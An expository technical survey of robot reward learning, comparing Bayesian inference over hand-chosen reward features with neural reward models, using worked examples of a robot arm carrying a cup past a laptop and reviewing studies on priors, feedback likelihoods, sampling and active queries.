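# Choosing between Bayesian inference over known reward features and flexible learned reward models

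## What a robot has to learn from people, and two ways to represent it

Reward learning is the area of robotics and machine learning concerned with inferring from people's behavior what they want a machine to do, so that engineers don't have to write the objective in advance. Objectives are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could put exact numbers on those trade-offs, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

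A robot that learns what a person wants needs a way to represent it, and researchers have mostly used one of two. The first is a probability distribution over how much each of a few named properties of behaviour matters to the person. The second is a neural network, a large adjustable function fitted to data, that scores behaviour directly from raw measurements or images. The choice affects how much the person has to teach and what kinds of mistakes the robot is likely to make.

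### A cup, a laptop and a person

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a seated person. This example is slightly adapted from Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), who ran theirs on a real seven-joint arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

A state describes the scene at one instant: the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states from the start of the motion to its end. A reward is a function that gives each trajectory a number, higher when the motion suits the person better. A feature is a measurable property of a state or trajectory, and Bobu and colleagues used three:

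- effort, the sum of the squared speeds along the motion;
- height, the cup's distance from the table, summed over the time steps;
- laptop intrusion, the sum over time steps of max(0, L − d), where d is the distance to the laptop and L is the radius of an imaginary sphere around it. The feature is zero while the cup stays outside the sphere and grows as the cup moves in.

Stack the three numbers into a list Φ(ξ) and give each a reward weight, a number that says how much the feature counts for this person and in which direction. The linear reward is the weighted sum:

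R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + w₃Φ₃(ξ)

A person who worries about spills has a strongly negative w₃. (Bobu and colleagues wrote a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign flipped.) The list contains nothing about the person's own body, so no setting of w₁, w₂ and w₃ can express the preference of someone who mainly wants hot coffee kept away from their lap.

### Feedback as a choice

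People can teach the arm in several ways. In a demonstration, the person guides the arm by hand through a whole motion. In a correction, the person pushes the arm while it carries out its own plan. In a preference query, the robot offers two motions and the person picks the better one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that query answers, demonstrations and corrections can all be treated as choices from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with high reward. For a query, the set contains the two motions offered. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown. For a correction, it contains every push they could have given, with each push translated into the motion that results when the robot bends its planned path to follow it. The designer has to guess the last two sets because nobody listed the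 options for the person, and a wrong guess can make the inference inaccurate.

The choice model turns "tends to" into a probability. The usual one is the Boltzmann model:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, and for pairs of options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

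In a made-up example, the robot offers a direct motion with effort 2, height 3 and laptop intrusion 4, and a detour with effort 4, height 3 and intrusion 0. The person's weights on these features are (−0.6, 0, −0.8). The direct motion earns −1.2 − 3.2 = −4.4 and the detour earns −2.4, a difference of 2. With β = 1, the probability that the person picks the detour is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With β = 0.5 it drops to 0.73, and with β = 3 it is above 0.99.

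The Boltzmann model describes people reasonably well, but it has known faults. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested one of them online. When participants chose between equally short routes to the left and right of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand route. The Boltzmann model treats each route as a separate option, so it predicted that the left share would fall to 23%. In fact, 41% went left. That group had only 37 people, but the fault is serious for demonstrations because many possible motions are nearly identical.

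The value of β matters too. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's reliability can badly damage the learned reward, and that fitting β separately to each type of feedback helps. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even work with richer models of human error has assumed that behaviour stays fixed over time, whereas somebody guiding a robot arm for the first time will probably get better at it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that no choice model will ever be free of error and study how much error the inference can tolerate. Both of the representations compared here usually rely on the Boltzmann formula, so the problem affects both.

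### Why feedback never settles the reward completely

Even with a perfect choice model, the robot could not fully determine the reward from the person's feedback. Both motions in the query above had a height of 3, so w₂ cancels out of the comparison and the robot learns nothing about it from the answer. Comparing motions of different heights would fix that, but some ambiguity would remain no matter how much feedback the person gave.

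One problem is that the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling the weights to (−1.2, 0, −1.6) and halving β to 0.5 gives 0.88 again. Choices therefore can't distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares less but chooses carefully. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the weights to vectors of length one, which makes values of β comparable across hypotheses. The original weights in the example satisfy this restriction, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

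Different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as the central difficulty. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every motion optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration by a perfect expert. The Boltzmann model rules out that case, but not subtler ones, because under a zero reward it predicts random choices, and most demonstrators are visibly not random.

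*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of feedback leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data. For example, adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ does not change the best behaviour, where h is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which later rewards count less. The amount added when the arm enters a state is subtracted, after discounting, when it leaves, so the additions cancel along the way. Demonstrations therefore cannot show whether such a term is present. They also cannot show the reward of states that the arm never reaches.

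The same analysis implies that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. If the person always picks the better motion, the robot learns only the order of the motions. If the person errs at the rate the Boltzmann formula gives, the robot can infer from the frequency of errors how much better one motion is than another. This requires endlessly repeated questions and errors of exactly the right form, so designers shouldn't count on it for a robot in a real kitchen.

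The ambiguity often does not matter if the robot needs only the best motion in the setting where it learned. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied leave the reward ambiguous only in ways that do not affect optimal behaviour there. The ambiguity can cause problems when the environment changes. They also proved that if the reward may depend on the state a step leads to, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can take arbitrary expected values wherever the new environment responds differently from the training one.

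Two rewards that fit the same comparisons can lead to different behavior when the length of the task varies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers two rewards that differ by a constant at every time step. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish them. But in a task that ends when the arm sets the cup down, a large positive constant rewards the arm for delaying, while a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly.

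A short feature set rules out most of these alternatives before the person gives any feedback, because few of them can be written as a weighted sum of effort, height and laptop intrusion. The designer is assuming that the person's actual reward can be written that way.

### The two representations

| | Structured inference | Flexible reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | a feature set and a prior over the weights | a network design and the raw input |
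| The robot learns | a probability distribution over a few weights | usually one setting of very many parameters |
| The feedback must determine | how much each feature counts | which properties matter, and how much |
| The main assumption | the feature set covers what the person cares about | the data vary enough to rule out coincidences |

Structured inference starts from a prior, the probability given to each possible set of weights before any feedback. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the person's choice under each set of weights and rescales the result, which gives the posterior. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person has the weights (−0.6, 0, −0.8) or cares only about effort, with weights (−1, 0, 0). The person picks the detour. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, so after a single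 answer the robot gives 88% to the first. (With continuous weights the exact calculation is usually out of reach, and programs draw samples from the posterior instead.)

Learning from little data depends on having only a few unknowns. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's average feature values and keeps no posterior. They proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient for it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, with a bound that does not depend on the number of states. They also showed that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus some leftover, the robot's shortfall against the expert is at most proportional to the largest value of the leftover. Omitting a trivial feature therefore does little harm, but the coffee's distance from the body is not trivial to someone who fears having it spilled on them.

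A flexible reward model replaces w·Φ(ξ) with a network that takes in the raw state, or a camera image, and outputs a score, so nobody has to foresee that the person's lap matters. But the feedback must then teach the robot which features matter, as well as how much. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same cup and laptop. A person demonstrates keeping the cup away from the laptop, and the motion also happens to keep the cup upright and follow a curve. A network can fit the demonstration with any of these properties, and only further demonstrations in which they don't all occur together can distinguish them. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues were arguing for their own method, in which people teach features one at a time, but the difficulty doesn't depend on how good that method is.

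These are the ends of a range. The table combines two decisions that a designer can make separately, whether to name the features and whether to keep a distribution over rewards or a single best guess. Jeon and colleagues write one Bayesian update for rewards of any form, and observe that researchers who use networks generally settle for the single reward that makes the feedback most probable, because the full update is often intractable. A robot could in principle keep a posterior over a network's parameters. The obstacle is computation, and *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that exact inference is intractable even in the simplest setting.

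A network can also take named features as its input, which lets it represent the preferences of, say, a person who cares about the laptop only when the cup is high. But it cannot recover information that the features leave out. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues stress that the feature set limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines the features.

### Origins, and the practical question

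Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The problem is to find the reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it two years later. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm assumes a reward that is linear in known features.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued against searching for a single reward function. In their small example, the expert's preferred action could lead to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the choice, so they kept a probability distribution over rewards. Their basic model used no features and gave each state its own reward, which is workable only when there are few states.

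Later work represented rewards with neural networks. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) first trained a network on precomputed features, then extended it to raw input. *Guided Cost Learning* and *Watch This* followed in 2016. *Watch This* used sensor measurements to learn costs for planning paths through urban environments. Researchers have since turned to general-purpose reward models for robots. Two examples, both cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), are RoboReward (2026), which works from images and language, and Robometer, which learns from comparisons between trajectories.

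A designer usually knows some of what a user will care about, but not all of it. The user will tolerate giving a handful of demonstrations or answering a few dozen questions, but not thousands. Under these conditions, the designer has to choose a representation that lets the robot move the cup across the table the way this user wants, and decide what the robot should do when that representation turns out to be wrong.

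## Choosing the features and the prior

Before the person gives any feedback, someone has to choose which features the reward can use and assign a prior probability to each setting of their weights. Feedback can correct a poor prior, but it can't add a missing feature that the person cares about.

### Where a feature list comes from

The designer usually chooses the features by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used four for a simulated car on a three-lane road: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road, and avoiding the other car. The last was −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise gaps between the cars, and the 7 and 3 reflect the proportions of a vehicle. A designer has to think of the right properties, include enough of them to tell one driver from another, and find a formula for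 each that matches what people mind.

Even when a feature represents the right property, its formula can measure that property badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, and they calculated its distance from the stove as the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Because a stove is large, the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge while the calculated distance still seemed safe.

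Katz and colleagues also measured how much their own hand-written list of features left out. Fifteen drivers each answered 100 preference queries, then 75 more as a test. Adding one feature computed by a neural network improved predictions of the test answers by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The list was adequate for some drivers but clearly too short for others, and a designer could hardly have known beforehand which drivers it would suit.

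The designer can also ask users which features matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people compare pairs of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell, and say which features decided their choice. The method treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that comparison. It creates new comparisons by swapping those features' values between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. If the person mentions only colour, one answer can become up to 32 training comparisons. In simulation, the method helped most when few features mattered.

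In their study of 36 people, describing the important features did not take significantly longer than plain comparison and caused no more frustration. Stating a preference on every feature took longer, and people found it harder. However, the participants worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, so they knew exactly which features mattered. Someone teaching a robot at home may not realise that they care about the laptop until the robot carries the cup over it.

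A language model can write a list of reward features from a description of the task. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, and scored the resulting motions from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). In one test, a person wanted a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, and the goal had moved since training. A reward learned over GPT-4o's features scored 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a reward learned directly from the arm's full state and 0.37 for random motions. GPT-4o tended to propose many irrelevant features, so the learned reward had too many weights for the few demonstrations available. Adding features one at a time, in response to the robot's mistakes, raised the score to 0.90.

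### Scale and correlation

The meaning of a weight depends on the units of its feature. If the designer measures height in centimetres instead of metres, the feature's values are a hundred times larger, so the same preference needs a weight a hundred times smaller. A prior that treats all weights alike would then imply that height probably matters far more than effort. Katz and colleagues avoided this by scaling their hand-written features to an average size of at most 1 along a trajectory, and by bounding the network's feature between −1 and 1.

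Correlation between features is harder to remove, because it often comes from the scene itself. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee et al., 2025) studies a driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone, which also moves it away from the centre of its lane. The usual update changes each weight in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature, so the car learns to avoid cones but also to put less weight on staying in the centre of its lane.

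Their remedy was to let the driver speak while steering. In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, learning from steering alone left a normalised mean squared error of 0.59 in the weights. The error fell to 0.30 when a language model picked out the features the driver's remark concerned and the update held the other weights nearly still. It fell to 0.08 when the language model also proposed how far and in which direction to move the weights. A study with 15 non-expert drivers also found lower error for the full method than for steering alone. But in a simulated arm task where avoiding a block meant moving away from the goal, picking out the features barely helped by itself (0.100 against 0.102).

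### Forms of prior

The simplest prior is uniform over the unit ball, meaning all weight vectors of length at most 1. This prior still builds in assumptions about the weights. With k features, each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√(k + 2), which is 0.41 for four features and 0.32 for eight, so adding features shrinks the expected size of each weight. The limit on length also makes the weights dependent, since one weight near 1 forces the rest towards zero.

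A Gaussian prior gives each weight a most likely value and a spread, which the designer can set separately for each feature. A Laplacian prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it suits a person who cares a lot about a few features and hardly at all about the rest. Ramachandran and Amir recommended either prior for the rewards of individual states, rather than for feature weights, when most of those rewards are negligible. Ng and Russell did not present their original algorithm as using a prior, but Ramachandran and Amir proved that it returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known.

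The prior can also come from earlier users' data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, used structured priors that express how closely tasks or demonstrators are related. In a simple version, the robot treats each user's weights as a draw from a population, estimates the population's average and spread from earlier users, and starts its estimate for a new user near that average.

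Katz and colleagues note that an earlier driving study learned similar reward functions for all its participants, and they suggest that telling drivers apart may require a more expressive feature set. If so, a population prior learned over a crude set of features could be narrow only because those features don't capture the differences between people.

Abi Nader and colleagues use a language model to set the prior. For each correction, the prior on every weight is a Gaussian centred on the current estimate. Its variance is about α, a constant the designer picks, for features that the accompanying remark concerns, and a tiny fraction of α for the others. However, a language model's judgement of what matters comes from people in general, and Peng, Li and colleagues caution that their method works only where the model's prior agrees with the behaviour the user wants.

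### What plays the part of a prior in a network

A typical reward network has no explicit prior on the importance of the laptop, but several design choices do a similar job. One is regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training. Penalising the sum of their squares gives the same result as finding the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred at zero, and penalising the sum of their absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior. Many parameters jointly determine how the laptop affects the score, so the designer can't easily use such priors on parameters to express a belief about laptops.

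A reward network's architecture and inputs rule out some rewards altogether. Katz and colleagues gave their network the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance to the other car. That distance can be the same whether the other car is ahead or behind, so when the other inputs also match, training cannot make the network's feature treat the two cases differently. *Masked IRL* (2025) deliberately narrows the inputs. It uses the person's instruction to infer which parts of the state are irrelevant, so that the reward network needs fewer demonstrations.

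Pretraining works more like a prior that data can revise. A network already fitted to other tasks or other people's judgements starts near those preferences, and a small amount of new feedback will not move it far. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) similarly starts with a reward function that a language model writes as code, then trains a network to learn a correction to add to it. For a simulated walking task, the language model chose the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them badly. Its reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and favoured not walking at all. The network could undo this, but it had to learn to cancel the prior before it could add anything useful.

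### Missing and irrelevant features

Leaving a feature off the list is also a choice of prior. A reward without a laptop term is the same as one whose laptop weight is zero, so the designer has given probability 1 to a weight of zero. Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so no feedback can change the weight.

A mistaken prior behaves differently. Suppose the true weight on laptop intrusion is −0.8, and each piece of feedback amounts to a noisy reading of that weight with variance 1. (Real feedback consists of choices, which complicates the arithmetic but not the point.) If the prior is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, then after n readings with average y the posterior mean is

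(m/v + n·y) / (1/v + n)

The prior counts for as much as 1/v readings. The table gives the posterior mean for three priors, assuming the readings average exactly −0.8.

| Readings | Mistaken: mean +0.4, variance 0.25 | Overconfident: mean 0, variance 0.01 | Feature omitted: mean 0, variance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.60 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0 |
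| 1,000 | −0.80 | −0.73 | 0 |

The mistaken prior has the wrong sign, so at first the robot would seek out the laptop. But this prior carries only as much weight as four readings, and after 20 readings the estimate has moved most of the way to the true value. The overconfident prior carries as much weight as 100 readings. If the user will answer only 20 questions, it is nearly as bad as leaving the feature out, although enough data would overcome it.

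A prior's influence fades with more data only if the prior gives the true weights some probability. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites this as a condition for the posterior mean to converge on the true weights. A designer can break the condition even without omitting a feature. Katz and colleagues defined their features so that higher values were assumed to be better, then allowed only non-negative weights, so their model cannot represent a driver who prefers lower values. The feedback must also carry information about the weight being learned. The robot learned nothing about w₂ from the earlier query because the two motions had equal height.

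Omitting a feature also distorts the weights of the features that remain. In the query from the previous section, a person with weights (−0.6, 0, −0.8) chose the detour over the direct motion 88% of the time. Without laptop intrusion on the list, the two motions differ only in effort, which is 4 for the detour and 2 for the direct motion. The only effort weight that produces 88% at β = 1 is +1. If the person answered this query many times, the robot would become almost certain that they prefer more effort, when in fact they dislike it.

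An irrelevant feature is much less dangerous, because its true weight is zero and any reasonable prior allows for that. Milli and colleagues compared the two errors by simulating a robot that may override orders from a person who sometimes errs. They measured how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant features still earned more than the obedient one and eventually reached the largest possible advantage, while a robot with missing features could earn less. They concluded that "erring on the side of extra features is far better" than having too few.

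That conclusion is strongest when data are plentiful. Their simulation drew every feature independently, so an irrelevant feature could correlate with a relevant one only by chance. On a real table, the apple may sit beside the laptop, so ten demonstrations of avoiding one are also demonstrations of avoiding the other. The experiments of Peng, Li and colleagues show how much a long list of features can hurt learning when demonstrations are few. A designer who follows the advice to include extra features therefore needs a prior that keeps them from doing harm while there are still few demonstrations.

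### A separate prior for each kind of feature

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, October 2026) builds such a prior for a robot that has already seen some demonstrations and is about to ask preference queries. People teach some features badly because they can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person attended to it. The ambiguity between β and the weights then arises for each feature separately. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, every laptop weight fits the demonstrations equally well, and the robot can't tell whether the person cares about the laptop. Standard inference assumes people attend equally to everything, so it tends to conclude that the laptop is unimportant.

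The October method first sorts the features into three groups. It finds the underspecified ones from how much they vary across the demonstrations, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The remaining features count as well taught. The robot then draws samples from the posterior that the demonstrations produced, fits a Gaussian to them, and edits that Gaussian group by group:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the means and covariances that the demonstrations gave.
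- For underspecified features, it sets the precision (one divided by the variance) to zero. The prior becomes flat, and only the queries determine these weights. The weight vector still has a maximum length of 1.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and the precision to c × τ. Here c is the share of the language model's votes that called the feature irrelevant, and τ is the median precision among the well-taught features.

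The votes came from GPT-5.2, which judged each feature ten times. The prompt told it to call a feature relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result, and to treat doubtful cases as irrelevant. Missing a feature is much worse than including an unnecessary one, so this instruction favours the worse error. The prior limits the damage because its precision is finite, so a user who cares about the sugar box can still teach the robot that it matters. However, the prior makes little use of how divided the votes are. A six-to-four vote for irrelevance gives a standard deviation only 1.3 times that of a unanimous one, and a majority for relevance removes the pull towards zero entirely.

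Merker and colleagues tested the prior on two simulated tasks with a seven-joint arm, each with four relevant features and four distractors. In Stove, the arm carries a sharp utensil. The relevant features are its distances from the stove, a person and an overhead rack, and how directly it points at the person. The distractors are a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box. In Coffee, the arm carries a cup. The relevant features are its distances from the laptop, the table and a person, and how upright it is. The distractors are an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features, with 20 combinations of neglected features across the two tasks. The robot then asked the queries it expected to be most informative. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test motions that the robot ranked highest, scaled by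 the range of rewards available.

The comparison method combined the same demonstrations with a uniform prior on the unit ball. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in Stove, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the pointing direction. Because this is the best of many results, the averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect.

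A version of the method that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero beat the uniform prior but fell short of the full method, so discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features also mattered. Fitting a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the uniform prior, so the benefit came from the edits. The method performs worse when it sorts features incorrectly. If it labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate, and the robot scores lower at first, until the queries replace the lost information.

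Each of the 12 participants in the user study tried both the ordinary and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. In the conditions with an explanation, participants were told which feature had been neglected and asked to focus on it when comparing motions. They answered ten queries for each of two versions of the Coffee task. The demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one version and the person in the other.

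The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, both p < 0.001). Their separate effects were about equal, and using both helped more than the sum of those effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, whereas the prior had no effect on workload. Participants showed no significant preference among the four conditions, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

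These are large effects for 12 people, but the robot's task was easier than it would be in a home. A simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed demonstrations, the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, and they told participants which four objectives to pursue. The study therefore shows that the prior works with real people's answers when the diagnosis is right, but not how often the diagnosis would be right with real people's demonstrations.

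Merker and colleagues ran the learning for a knife-carrying arm in simulation, with ten queries, and then executed the highest-ranked motions on a real arm beside a stove and a stand-in for a cat. With the informed prior, the knife stayed clear of both, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the uniform prior, it passed closer to the cat or the stove when the demonstrations had neglected that object. When they had neglected the knife's pointing direction, both priors produced similar motions. The available motions varied widely in where the knife pointed, so even queries chosen under the uniform prior taught the robot about this feature.

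## Inferring the weights from a person's feedback

Once the robot has a feature set and a prior, it applies Bayes' rule to each piece of feedback. If w stands for the weights and c for what the person chose from a set of options C, then

P(w | c, C) ∝ P(c | w, C) × P(w)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior after one piece of feedback becomes the prior for the next. This is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the weights. For example, people break that assumption when they give a second demonstration to make up for something the first lacked.

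### A likelihood for each kind of feedback

For a preference query between motions ξ₁ and ξ₂, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(ξ₁ chosen | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·[Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)]))

Sometimes people can't tell the two motions apart, and forcing them to choose adds noise. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows a third answer, "about equal". This adds a parameter, δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. The probability of choosing ξ₁ drops to 1/(1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁))), and the probability of choosing ξ₂ is the same expression with ξ₁ and ξ₂ swapped. The remaining probability is that of answering "about equal". With δ = 1, the value used in the paper, this is 46% when the two motions are equally good.

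A person can also hit an emergency stop. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* treats this as a choice of when to stop the planned motion, whether after zero steps, one step, two steps or more. The formula compares the reward collected up to each stopping time.

There are two common likelihoods for demonstrations. The first applies the Boltzmann formula to whole motions:

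P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)) over every possible motion ξ′

The second treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one per action, where the person tends to pick actions that lead to high reward later. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* uses this version because chance can affect what happens next. For example, someone steering a robot across a slippery floor has to react to each skid, so they cannot pick the whole path in advance.

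### Two answers and three candidates

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the robot uses two features, closeness to the laptop and height above the table, both scaled from 0 to 1. It considers only three candidates, all equally likely at first:

- A = (−1, 0), a person who only wants the cup kept away from the laptop;
- B = (0, −1), a person who only wants the cup kept low;
- C = (−0.7, −0.7), a person who wants both.

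The robot first offers one motion with features (0.2, 0.8), which is far from the laptop but high, and another with features (0.8, 0.2), which is low but close to the laptop. The person picks the first. Under A, the two motions earn −0.2 and −0.8, a difference of 0.6, so with β = 5 the likelihood of this choice is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. Next the robot offers (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the person picks the lower one.

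| | A: laptop only | B: height only | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of the first answer | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| Posterior after one answer | 0.635 | 0.032 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of the second answer | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.891 |
| Posterior after two answers | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The first answer nearly eliminates B. It leaves C's probability unchanged, because someone with C's weights would have no preference between the two motions. A still leads slightly after the second answer, even though that answer suggests the person cares about height. Someone with A's weights would have no preference between the motions in the second pair and would pick the lower one half the time, so one such answer is only mild evidence against A. If the person gave the same answer to the same question again, C would move ahead, with a probability of 0.59 against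 0.35 for A.

The robot can average the three candidates by their final probabilities instead of choosing one. This gives weights of about (−0.81, −0.37), which would keep the cup well clear of the laptop and fairly low. The inference depends on height being in the feature set, since without it the robot couldn't tell the second pair apart.

### The sum over every possible motion

Computing the likelihood of a query answer requires a sum over only two options. For a demonstration, treated as a choice among whole motions, the sum is Z(w), which covers every possible motion and can't be computed exactly for a real arm. Even a crude model of an arm, with seven joints, three possible movements per joint and ten time steps, has about 2.5 × 10³³ possible motions. Z(w) also changes with the weights, so the robot would have to compute a new sum for every candidate set of weights.

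Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, left Z(w) out. Their posterior after a set of demonstrations is proportional to the prior times exp(β w·S), where S is the sum of the demonstrated motions' features. This takes very little computation, but it can shift the robot's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that in the example above only four motions are possible, (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), and the person demonstrates the first. That motion is the best available on both features, and the exact calculation raises the probability of C from 0.33 to 0.45. Without Z(w), the probability of C falls to 0.25, because the shortcut uses only the reward of the demonstrated motion, which is lower under C than under A or B, and leaves out how much worse the alternatives would have been. Bıyık and colleagues set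 β for demonstrations to 0.02, which limits how far a demonstration can move the posterior in either direction. They also followed the demonstrations with queries, which can correct errors the demonstrations introduce.

Another remedy is to sum over a sample of motions, but its accuracy depends on whether the sample includes the motions a person might plausibly have shown. The action-by-action likelihood needs only a sum over the actions available at each step, but the robot must solve a planning problem for every candidate set of weights to get the value of each action. This takes little computation in a small grid but a lot for a robot arm.

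### Grids and samples

Bayes' rule contains a second total, which makes the posterior sum to 1. This total is easy to compute with three candidates. With continuous weights, the simplest approach is to lay a grid over them and treat each grid point as a candidate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* uses 1,000 points to get exact answers for its simplified problem. Grids quickly become impractical as features are added, because ten values per weight means 1,000 points for three features but 100 million for the eight features in Merker and colleagues' tasks.

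The usual alternative is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from the posterior without computing its total:

1. Start at any allowed set of weights w.
2. Propose a new set w′ by adding a small random step.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood at w′, do the same at w, and divide the first result by the second.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at w if the move fails.
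5. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

The program discards the early positions, and the remaining recorded positions are distributed like the posterior. The total in Bayes' rule cancels in step 3 because it is the same at w and w′, but Z(w) differs between them and does not cancel, so demonstrations remain difficult even with sampling.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, drew 1,000 samples this way, using a version of the algorithm that adjusts its step size as it runs. To speed up sampling, they replaced the likelihood of a query answer with min(1, exp(w·[Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)])). Every set of weights that scores the chosen option at least as high as the rejected one then gets a likelihood of 1. In the three-candidate example (with β included), A and C would tie at 0.49 after the first answer instead of 0.64 and 0.33.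 The shortcut still penalises weights that contradict the answer, which is the main requirement, but it no longer distinguishes weights that slightly favour the chosen option from those that strongly favour it.

### Choosing the next question

A robot that picks its own questions can learn faster than one that asks at random. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for this called volume removal. The robot looks for the pair of motions for which it expects the person's answer to remove the most probability from the distribution over weights, before rescaling. The expected amount removed is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the robot's predicted probability that the person will pick the first motion, and it is highest at p = 0.5.

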